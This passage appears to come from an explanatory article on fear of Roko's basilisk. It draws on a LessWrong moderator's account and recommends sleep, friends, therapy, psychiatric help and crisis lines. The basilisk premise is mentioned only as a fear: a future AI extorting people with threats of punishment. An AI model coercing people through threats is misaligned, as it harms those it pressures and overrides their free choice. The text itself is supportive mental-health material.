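A person can decide not to help and still be afraid, and more calculation may not remove the fear. The middle guess of 1 in 500,000 is roughly the chance that a thirty-year-old in Britain will die on a given day, and few thirty-year-olds dread that. The frightened person might reply that the punishment would be worse than death, but worrying does not make it less likely.

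There is no good research on people frightened by the basilisk in particular. The most useful first-hand account is *Worrying less about acausal extortion* (2023), by Raemon, a LessWrong moderator. About once a month, a new user wrote to the site about this fear. Other users explained why the threat doesn't work, and the new user answered with a special case that nobody had covered. Raemon came to think that for many of these people, worrying led to more worrying, and no explanation would have satisfied them.

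One reader replied that they had been afraid for about ten months. They had spent the previous few days reading pages about the fear, including Raemon's, and felt stuck. Raemon had suggested a more interesting topic, a theory of how distant civilisations might agree on decent norms, but the reader found it made the subject a bit scarier.

Explanations do help some people. *Roko's basilisk* was written after distressed LessWrong readers emailed its editors for help, at a time when LessWrong was deleting discussion of the subject, including most of the refutations. The article reports that others have worked through the fear and calmed down. Reading a good answer once is different from rechecking it every night. Therapists who treat obsessive worry find that reassurance brings only temporary relief, so they help people leave the question unanswered and get on with something else. Horosphere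 has asked for a very powerful counterargument, if not a proof. A person who needs every possibility ruled out before relaxing will never relax about anything.

Raemon's practical suggestions are ordinary ones, and Raemon calls them first guesses:

- Get enough sleep, food and exercise, starting with a ten-minute walk if exercise is a struggle.
- Spend time with friends doing other things.
- Ask a friend to take the worry seriously for one or two conversations, preferably in person or by video, with the aim of understanding it well enough to move on.
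- See a therapist, or try a self-help book based on cognitive behavioural therapy.
- Ask a psychiatrist about anxiety or depression if the thoughts are intrusive and persistent. Raemon guesses that this is relevant for more than 30% of people who have worried for over a month.

A therapist doesn't need to know decision theory, as a commenter on Raemon's post points out. *Roko's basilisk* notes that therapists, especially at universities, have often seen people made miserable by philosophical ideas or an overactive conscience. Cognitive behavioural therapy has a good record with anxiety, whatever the anxiety is about. Anyone whose fear has led to thoughts of suicide or self-harm should contact a crisis line or the emergency services straight away.
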